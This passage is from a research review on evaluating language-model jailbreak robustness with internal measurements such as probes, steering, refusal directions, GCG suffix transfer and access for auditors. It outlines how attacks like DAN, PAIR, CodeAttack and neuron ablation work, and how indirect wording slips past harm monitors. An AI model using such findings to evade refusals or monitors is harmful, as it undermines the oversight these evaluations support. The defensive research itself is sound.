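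TamperBench includes no prompt attacks, so it cannot directly test whether internal measurements predict their success. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) provides a small part of the missing comparison. It found that three prompt attacks were much less severe than fine-tuning a model on jailbreak prompts with harmful replies. TamperBench also reveals little about hidden-state attacks, because it includes only one. That attack was fairly mild on the 7–8B models, but Hossain and colleagues did not tune its settings because each run took so much compute.

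A ranking based on internal measurements should also beat one based on a few replies. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted the ASRs of 79 models from outputs alone. For each new model, they turned its replies to a few prompts into vectors and found already-tested models that replied in similar ways. They then combined those models' ASRs with the attack success rate on the new model for the same prompts. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, they identified the most susceptible quarter of models with a score of 0.94; guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The prompts came from the same pool as the full test, which made this easier than predicting an unfamiliar attack, but the result is still a demanding baseline for any method that needs white-box access.

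### Can a probe tell whether a jailbreak will work?

Predicting whether a single prompt will succeed is a different problem, because the evaluator already has the prompt. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Including the plain requests, they made 10,800 attempts on each of five models. They trained one linear and two non-linear kinds of probe on the hidden states at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would comply.

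To test the probes on attack methods seen in training, the researchers set aside a random fifth of the data, half of it successful attempts. For unseen methods, they left each of the most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. The ranges span the results for the three kinds of probe.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Probe accuracy, familiar methods | Average accuracy, unseen methods |
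|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral-8B | 36% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The probes may have learned to recognise attack methods more than the reasons those methods work. On Ministral, for example, one role-play prompt succeeded for over 90% of requests, while half of the methods succeeded for 26% or fewer. A probe that only recognised the role play would do well on familiar methods but could not predict whether a new one would work. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the hidden states.

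But the results for unseen methods are hard to interpret. The sizes of the test sets suggest that each includes every request tried with a method, so most contain far more failures than successes. On Llama-3.2-3B, no method succeeded for more than 14% of requests. Always predicting failure would therefore be right at least 86% of the time, well above the probes' 55–64%. The probes had trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, so they probably predicted success too often. They may still have ranked the prompts usefully, but accuracy does not measure that.

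Probes that predict poorly can still detect something that affects a model's behavior. Kirch and colleagues used one kind of non-linear probe to steer the models, which raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 5%.

### Predicting which suffixes transfer

Prediction works better within one family of attacks. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to produce 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They did this for four models. For a request $p$ and a suffix $s$, they measured how far the suffix moved the hidden state away from the refusal direction $r$:

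$$\text{push} = h(p) \cdot r - h(p + s) \cdot r.$$

They combined this push with the request's original position along the refusal direction and how far the suffix moved the hidden state in other directions. These features explained 69% of the variation in success for Qwen 2.5, 59% for Llama 2, 50% for Vicuna and 19% for Llama 3.2. The push was the most important feature in every model except Vicuna. With the other features at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen 2.5 and about 3 in Llama 3.2.

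These figures measure how well the features fit the data, so they don't show how well the features would predict new attacks. When Ball and colleagues tried Qwen's suffixes on Llama 3.2, in one of two tests across models, none of the three features had a statistically significant effect, probably because so few of the suffixes worked. An evaluator who can measure the push also already has the suffix, so they could run the model and read its reply instead.

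A more useful measurement would predict how a model will respond to prompts that nobody has tried on it. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* offers some evidence that static diagnostics can help. It compared 20 open-weight models by running 10,000 ordinary instructions through each and checking whether their hidden states placed the same instructions close together. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model tended to work on models with similar hidden states, and no very similar pair had low transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer, so two models may be open to the same jailbreaks even if their hidden states differ.

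## When do internal measurements mislead?

An internal measurement can be accurate and still reveal little about robustness. It may track something that doesn't cause the model to refuse, or something that changes when a user rewords the request. Faulty labels can also make a measurement look better than it is.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model's hidden states can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even if the model has little resistance to attack. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used small probes to detect harmful prompts before the model had written anything. The probes reached up to 99% accuracy, and the signal was present even when the model went on to comply.

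Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's message, harmful requests that the model accepted had hidden states close to those of harmful requests it refused. At the last template token (one of the special tokens between the message and the reply), the accepted harmful requests had hidden states closer to those of harmless requests it accepted. The model thus seems to represent harmfulness at the end of the message and its decision at the last template token. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

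To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, a direction that only triggered refusals could not have produced "Certainly".

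Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its harmfulness signal. A score that measures only how well a model separates harmful from harmless text, such as the Alignment Quality Index, could therefore stay high in a model that has stopped refusing.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues tested which harmful requests a model would accept by removing the template tokens, which makes models refuse less. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar repeated this step on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026). They found that refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent, and that compliance did not rise. Many of the requests counted as accepted had not received a compliant answer.

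They still found support for the distinction with a different test, on 15 models. For two models, A and B, it uses only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that A's harm score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. The test statistic is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If the scores depend only on the request, both models' scores rank the prompts the same way, so a $\pi_{AB}$ of 0.7 implies a $\pi_{BA}$ of 0.3, and $\Pi$ is 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, $\pi_{AB}$ and $\pi_{BA}$ might both be 0.7, which makes $\Pi$ 0.4.

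The most closely tested score came from Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built. It compares a prompt's hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The score's $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the last token of the message and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

A reading that is independent of the model's decision would be a valuable check on it, but such readings did not detect harm very well in one study. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar reworded 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests and let each monitor flag as many harmless ones as the model itself refused. The models refused 32% of the harmful requests. Latent Guard caught 23% from the last token of the message and 44% from the last template token. Of 38 ways of reading the hidden states, every one that clearly detected harm better than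 the model's refusals also followed the model's decisions, so a prompt that changes such a decision is likely to change the reading too.

Attacks also differ in how they affect the harmfulness and refusal signals. *HARC* (2026) reports that DAN, a role-play jailbreak, suppresses the refusal signal while the model processes the prompt but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, lowers the harmfulness signal but activates the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppresses both. A harmfulness probe would therefore have a better chance of catching DAN than CodeAttack.

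The result also depends on when an evaluator measures. *HARC* reports that both signals recover strongly during the replies to DAN and PAIR, but *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful and harmless content became harder to separate as a harmful reply went on. These results are compatible, because a signal can return during a reply and still become less distinct as the reply gets longer.

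### Probes that learn wording

Like the Alignment Quality Index, most probes use harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. A probe can learn to tell the datasets apart by style and still score well on new prompts from them.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained to detect harmful prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar datasets. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, the same kind of probe identified between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and the training data. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless versions of one dataset. After the researchers also changed the phrasing, it flagged only 4%.

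A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The datasets are therefore easy to tell apart by their wording, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on it. The rewritten prompts are a better test of that because they keep the phrasing and change the meaning.

A stricter way to test a probe is to leave a whole dataset out of its training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 17 datasets and four models. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under the usual test to 0.912 under the stricter one. Across the four models, the usual test overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly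 by recognising which dataset they came from.

A prompt's topic can mislead a probe in the same way. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, such as deploying malware and analysing it in an authorised investigation. Probes for five models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 main pairs. With thresholds set to catch about 95% of harmful prompts in the original data, the probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs and 69–99% of the harmless ones.

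In 83–93% of the pairs, the harmful request nevertheless scored higher than its harmless partner. This can happen if the topic shifts both scores. Suppose the requests in one pair score 5 and 4, and those in a pair on a more alarming topic score 9 and 8. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to flag the harmful request that scored 5 will also flag the harmless one that scored 8.

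The errors matter most if they occur on prompts that succeed as attacks. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. Given eight tries at each, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The table shows how many of the indirect versions each of three internal monitors caught when set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

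| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Two graders compared the answers with the original requests and judged at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344, so the softer requests were not simply milder. Text-only classifiers also missed more of the answered requests, so the problem is not specific to hidden states. Still, an internal harm score can be least reliable on the prompts that matter most for robustness.

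The best reply to these results is that the probes are faulty and the models still contain the relevant information. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were at least 96% accurate. However, this test used the original datasets, so the models could have relied on the same cues as the probes. Schwarz found that probes trained on matched pairs scored 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. A similarly trained classifier that saw only words scored 0.955, so better training data may matter more than access to hidden states.

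Another remedy is to ask the model to classify the prompt and then read its hidden states. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to do this after the user's message and tested probes on datasets the probes weren't trained on. AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to choose between the unexplained labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe measures harmfulness itself.

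### A feature that can be read may not be used

Training a probe can show that hidden states correlate with labels, but not that the model uses the feature the probe detects. In the toy model with the hidden state (10, 1), only the second number affects the answer. If the first number were higher for harmful prompts, a probe could use it to identify them perfectly, even though changing it would never change a reply.

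An intervention with a matched random control can test whether a feature matters. Karne ran one on the safety classifier Qwen3Guard, which had flagged only 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Karne used half of the requests to calculate how hidden states shift, on average, when indirect wording is made blunt, then added that average shift to the hidden states for the other half.

| Vector added to the hidden states | Flagged at half size | Flagged at full size |
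|---|---|---|
| Shift from indirect to blunt wording | 91% | 100% |
| The same shift without its harm component | 57% | 85% |
| Shift calculated from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction of the same length | 28% | 26% |

The random control rules out general disruption as the cause. The shift from harmless requests suggests that this guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm.

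A guard's behaviour can change while its harm reading stays almost the same. For the row without the harm component, Karne removed the part of the shift that lay along the guard's harm direction. The harm reading hardly moved, but the share of flagged requests still rose from 26% to 85%. An evaluator who watched only that reading would not have expected the verdicts to change. The experiment covers one guard and one way of finding directions, and other hidden-state features may still carry information about harm.

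Even a feature with a proven effect may be one of several that can produce the same behaviour. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three models without safety training for small sets of neurons that produce refusals. Each set contained less than 1% of the neurons they considered. Switching off a set raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. But when they repeated the search on one model, the sets overlapped by only 26%.

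The random control is also less strict than it seems, because the search favoured neurons whose removal makes the model comply, while the random neurons were not selected for this effect. A stricter control would search equally long for neurons that affect an unrelated behaviour, then check whether removing them also weakens refusal. Without it, we know that the neurons found can affect refusal, but not that the model normally uses them to refuse.

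### Validation against flawed labels

Researchers usually validate an internal score by comparing it with replies that a judge has labelled. The Refusal Alignment Score also uses attack success rates to set its scale, so the judge's errors affect the score itself.

Random errors by the judge usually make a good internal score look worse, because they weaken its correlation with the judge's labels, but errors that the judge and the score share can make the score look better. For example, if a judge counts stock refusal phrases and an internal score predicts those phrases, the two will agree even when the phrases are a poor indicator of harm.

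Labelling errors can also create an apparent advantage over the model's own refusals, as the study by Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar shows. Let $\hat\pi$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Let $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ be the shares of refused and answered requests that a monitor flags. The monitor's gain over the refusals is

$$\Delta = -\hat\pi\,(1 - h_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - \hat\pi)\,h_{\text{ans}}.$$

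The model typically refused 32% of requests. Latent Guard, applied at the last template token, typically flagged 94% of the requests that the model refused and 18% of those it answered. Compared with the model's own refusals, Latent Guard therefore lost $0.32 \times 0.06 = 0.02$ on refused requests and gained $0.68 \times 0.18 = 0.12$ on answered ones, so all of its advantage came from requests labelled as answered.

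Those labels came from a search for refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded in ways the search missed. Much of the monitor's apparent advantage over the model therefore came from the search's errors. Some of the advantage was real, though, because when the researchers read the openings of 12 replies to requests that the monitor had flagged, three or four complied outright.

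Most intervention tests rely on judges too, but comparing two conditions removes part of the error. From the formula for the expected attack success rate, the measured difference between a push and its random control is

$$(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,(\theta_{\text{push}} - \theta_{\text{control}}).$$

Suppose that in both conditions the judge detects 80% of real successes and wrongly counts 20% of failures as successes. A true difference of 50 percentage points between the conditions will then appear as 30. When the error rates are the same in both conditions, they shrink a difference but cannot create one. If an optimised push produces more garbled or half-compliant replies than a random one, the judge may make more errors on them. People would then need to label a sample of replies from each condition.

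Even with better labels, if developers train a model to improve an internal score, the score may rise without the model becoming more robust.

### Models with different hidden states

Researchers cannot directly compare the hidden states of unrelated models. These states often differ in length, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one model's hidden state has no particular connection to the tenth number in the other's.

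A reference model helps compare models within a family, because variants of the same original model usually keep similar coordinates. But further training can change those coordinates, and then the score can drop even though the model is no less safe. A reference model also doesn't make scores comparable between families.

Schwarz used the same rule to set thresholds for every model and got 8.9 for a Llama model and 66.4 for Mistral 7B, so the raw scores of these models are not comparable. Normalisation corrects for differences in scale. Karne divided each model's harm reading by its standard deviation on harmless prompts, but still warned against comparing the sizes of the normalised readings between models.

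The same reading can have different effects in different models. Suppose model A refuses when its harm reading exceeds 1 standard deviation, and model B refuses only above 4. At a reading of 2, A refuses and B answers. Stating the size of a push relative to the hidden state has the same limitation, as the toy models with the states (10, 1) and (10, 5) showed.

Measures based on rankings, such as AUROC or the statistic $\Pi$, don't require models to share coordinates because they depend only on how scores rank prompts within each model. They can show whether a score sorts prompts equally well in two models, but not whether the models are equally hard to attack. For that, evaluators need an outcome that means the same thing in both models, such as the share of requests that receive harmful help.

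### What would make an internal measure valid?

A valid measure needs a defined target, because recognising harm, planning to refuse and resisting attack are different properties. Evidence that a measure tracks one of them does not show that it tracks another. One simple test is to apply the measure to a model that has been trained to answer harmful requests but still recognises them as harmful. A measure of robustness should give that model a low score.

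Internal measurements need controls for simpler explanations. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe that detected malicious instructions in a web page banner with an AUC of 0.998. When they replaced the instructions with gibberish of the same length, in the same position and font, the probe could not reliably tell the gibberish from the real attack. It may have learned to detect banners with text in them. But with only 20 test cases of each kind, the experiment is too small to rule out that the content had an effect.

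The researchers also tested instructions hidden in text the model reads. A classifier given only four numbers, including the increase in prompt length, separated attacked pages from clean ones perfectly, while the hidden-state probes had AUCs of only 0.705 and 0.771. For harmfulness probes, a similar control is a text classifier trained on the same examples.

Showing that a measured feature is causally relevant requires two tests. First, changing the feature should change how often the model complies, by more than a matched random control does and without making the replies incoherent. Second, when something else makes the model comply, the measurement should also change. The harm reading in Qwen3Guard failed a test of the second kind, because the guard's verdicts changed while the reading stayed the same.

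Finally, the measure has to predict the success of attacks that researchers did not use to design it. They should choose the layer, threshold and other settings first, then test the measure on whole families of attacks they have not used before, and preferably on new models too. Testing on new prompts from a dataset they have already used is not enough, as Fomin's results show. The measure should also predict attack success better than a method that uses only the model's outputs and takes little compute.

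## What access and effort do these evaluations need, and how should they be reported?

Most of the internal measurements described so far come from small open-weight models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers. An outside evaluator can usually make only a few of these measurements on a closed model.

### What each method requires

| Access | What an evaluator can run with it |
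|---|---|
| Output text | Fixed jailbreaks, repeated sampling, rewriting by a second language model |
| Token probabilities | Margins, refusal-token probabilities, comparisons of next-token distributions |
| Reading hidden states | Representation drift, probes, RAS, N-GLARE, the Alignment Quality Index |
| Changing hidden states | Random pushes, steering, ablation, activation patching |
| Gradients | GCG, optimised latent perturbations |
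| Changing weights | Fine-tuning, pruning |

An output test can need internal access. GCG, for example, changes only the prompt, but its search uses the model's gradients. Without gradients, an evaluator can find a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one, or use a search that needs only the model's replies.

None of these tests requires a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model through an interface but not copy its parameters. The paper lists gradient-based attacks, latent attacks and fine-tuning among the methods this allows.

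The usual labels for access are imprecise. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading replies, and grey-box access is anything between that and white-box access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as more than grey-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in grey-box access. An evaluation report should therefore list what the evaluator could do with the model.

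### Who has that access?

Developers can run every test on their own models, and anyone can run them on open-weight models. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, points out that closed models are available only through interfaces their developers control. Outside evaluators therefore depend on an agreement with the developer.

Developers have reasons to refuse evaluators full access, since model weights are expensive to produce and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Partial access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its hidden states, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. They argue that developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's permissions and recording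 what evaluators do.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading closed models had until then relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* more cautiously called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, since it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, but left open when an audit needs more. These positions are compatible because the access an audit needs depends on the claim it is meant to support.

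Access had improved only somewhat by January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited". Its examples of deeper access are tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Time is another constraint. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to choose layers, build controls and repeat a surprising result.

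The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act, may widen access. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and logits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These are only examples, and Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. They interpret its "best practice" standard as black-box access and reserve white-box access for "more innovative" evaluations. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by requesting access to them.

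A technical solution may be easier to agree on than a transfer of weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts the data in its memory so that even its operator cannot read it. The evaluators kept their prompts secret from Google, and Google kept the weights secret from the evaluators, who received only aggregate results. This secrecy is guaranteed only if the cloud provider, which was Google in this pilot, does not collude with the chip manufacturer.

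The pilot benchmarked the model's outputs. In principle, an enclave could also run a probe or a steering test and return only the final score, keeping the hidden states inside. A limited search found no laboratory or government evaluator that publishes an internal robustness score for its models.

### What do the tests cost to run?

Static scores save time on each new model, but setting them up can use much of that saving. Huang and colleagues timed RAS on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, and compared it with a behavioural test that generates and judges replies to a full set of harmful requests. Let $T_{\text{setup}}$ be the set-up time, $T_{\text{RAS}}$ the time to score one new model, $T_{\text{test}}$ the time for one behavioural test, and $k$ the number of ASRs that the evaluator still has to measure for calibration. If each of those takes as long as one behavioural test,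 RAS is faster for $N$ new models when

$$N > \frac{T_{\text{setup}} + k\,T_{\text{test}}}{T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{RAS}}}.$$

The first four rows of the table come from the study, and the last two apply this formula.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 455 s | 186 s | 284 s |
| RAS, per new model | 90 s | 41 s | 55 s |
| Behavioural test, per model | 572 s | 6,310 s | 2,025 s |
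| ASRs used for calibration | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| New models to break even, ASRs already measured | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New models to break even, ASRs still to measure | 11 | 7 | 7 |

If the calibration ASRs are already available, RAS is faster from the first model, although it saves only 27 seconds on Llama. If the evaluator has to measure all eight Llama ASRs first, RAS breaks even at 11 models. Scoring those 11 takes about 100 minutes, while testing them all directly takes 105. These times exclude choosing the layers by hand, which could easily take longer than the five minutes saved.

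RAS is therefore most useful to someone who tests many versions of one model, such as a developer checking a model throughout training. It saves time only if the evaluator then skips some behavioural tests. On Llama, once the set-up is complete, screening every version with RAS saves time if fewer than about 84% of them also get the behavioural test. A shorter behavioural test would reduce the time saved.

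The evidence that N-GLARE is efficient is weaker. Lin and colleagues report that it uses less than 1% of the tokens that red-teaming does, but they count each forward pass as one token, however much stored text the model processes. For red-teaming, they count every token written by the attacking model, the model under test and the judge. If the conversations have the same number of turns, N-GLARE's count will be below 1% of red-teaming's whenever those three models together write more than 100 tokens per turn.

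N-GLARE probably saves a good deal of time, because a model can process stored text much faster than it can write new text. Lin and colleagues report that it takes less than 1% of the time red-teaming takes. That figure excludes the time needed to process the benign conversations and calculate the score, though they consider this time small. Someone also had to produce the stored attacks, and those attacks don't adapt to the model under test.

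Intervention tests usually take more work than a fixed output test because they need a new reply to each request at every setting. A steering test with 26 layers, four push sizes and 24 requests produces 2,496 replies to judge. Adding one random control for each setting doubles this to 4,992.

### An order for combining the tests

Since the low-effort tests can miss weaknesses and the thorough ones take a lot of work, an evaluator could combine them in four stages. The studies behind this sequence tested its parts separately, so it is not yet clear whether the full sequence finds more weaknesses than prompt attacks do with the same effort.

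The first stage tests the model's outputs under a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what access they have and how many tries they get. As usual when comparing attack success rates, these tests need plain requests as a baseline, equal numbers of tries and human labels for a sample of replies.

The next stage is a static screen. For variants of one model, the evaluator can use RAS or measure how far the hidden states have moved from those of a trusted version, with the average probability of a refusal token as a comparison. A bad result is a reason to test that variant sooner and more thoroughly. High-stakes models should go through the later stages even if they do well here, because the dissociated models passed their static audits.

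In the third stage, the evaluator perturbs the hidden states at several fixed budgets, compares each perturbation with random ones of the same size, and checks that the replies remain coherent. Jiang and colleagues recommend running latent attacks, steering at a few middle layers, and measuring how quickly harmful fine-tuning breaks the model. But steering at only a few layers may miss a weakness as narrow as the one in their own dissociated Gemma.

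Where the output and internal results disagree, the evaluator moves to attacks optimised for that particular model. For a closed model, these should be prompt attacks, because they show whether a user could reach the weakness. Both the success rate and the search effort are informative. When Jiang and colleagues ran GCG on their two Llama models, the search reached its target opening for all 25 requests on the dissociated model and for 22 on the base model. Successful searches took a median of 21 steps on the dissociated model and 166 on the base model.

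Output and internal tests can also agree and both be wrong. Running optimised attacks on a few randomly chosen models whose results agree would show how often both tests miss a vulnerability.

### When the results agree or disagree

| | Pushes do little more than the random control | Pushes do much more than the random control |
|---|---|---|
| **Few prompt attacks succeed** | Evidence of robustness to the attacks and pushes tested | Possible hidden weakness; try optimised prompt attacks |
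| **Many prompt attacks succeed** | Unsafe if people confirm the successes; check the judge and the push | Unsafe; the internal result may help locate the weakness |

Low attack success rates on both kinds of test are the most reassuring result, but they apply only to the layers, budgets and attacks tested. A weakness that appears only in the internal test is already a practical risk in an open-weight model, while in a closed model it is a reason to search harder for a prompt with the same effect.

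If prompts instead succeed but pushes add little, the judge may be wrongly flagging replies as harmful, the prompts may exploit a different mechanism, or the evaluator may have pushed at the wrong layer. The model may also already comply so often, as Dolphin did, that a push can hardly make it worse. If the harmful replies are confirmed, the model is unsafe under that threat model, regardless of the internal test results.

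A static score and an intervention can also give conflicting results, for example if retraining lowers a model's RAS without weakening its refusals. The intervention is then better evidence because it measures a change in behaviour.

### What to report

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditor's access and methods. For internal tests, readers need at least the exact model version, the threat model, and the following details.

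| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Which layers, and how the evaluator chose them | RAS on Llama: layers 22–30, chosen by eye |
| Token position | Which tokens the evaluator read or changed | RAS: the last token of the formatted prompt |
| Budget | The size of the push, how it is measured, and the number of search steps | Steering: 6% of the average length of a hidden state at that layer |
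| Seeds | The number of random directions and repeated runs | Jiang and colleagues: three runs of each fine-tuning test, but one of each steering test |
| Reference model | The exact version, and any calibration models | RAS on Llama: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and seven calibration models |
| Judge | The exact version, and its error rates on human-labelled replies | Jiang and colleagues: a 13-billion-parameter classifier for final results, a 7-billion one for fine-tuning curves |
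| Intervals | The number of requests and the uncertainty of each rate | GCG on the dissociated Llama: 52% of 25 requests, 95% interval 34–70% |

The same name can cover different tests. Jiang and colleagues ran one version of their latent attack with 10 search steps and a limit on the size of each number in the perturbation, and another with 16 steps and a limit on the perturbation's total length. A reader told only that they used a "latent attack" could not reproduce either version.

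The calibration models matter even to someone interested in a single family, because the RAS formula uses a median across all calibrated families. When Huang and colleagues recalibrated Llama using weakened versions of the reference, this median also changed. With the old median, those versions' scores would have moved by an average of 8.6 points instead of 3.2. Adding a new family can therefore change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

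Separate intervals can hide a real difference between two models tested on the same requests. For GCG's success rates on the dissociated Llama and its base, the 95% intervals are 34–70% and 6–35%. They overlap slightly, but comparing the models request by request gives a p-value of 0.004. Publishing the result for each request lets readers make such comparisons. These results can be published without the suffixes or vectors that worked, which could help an attacker.
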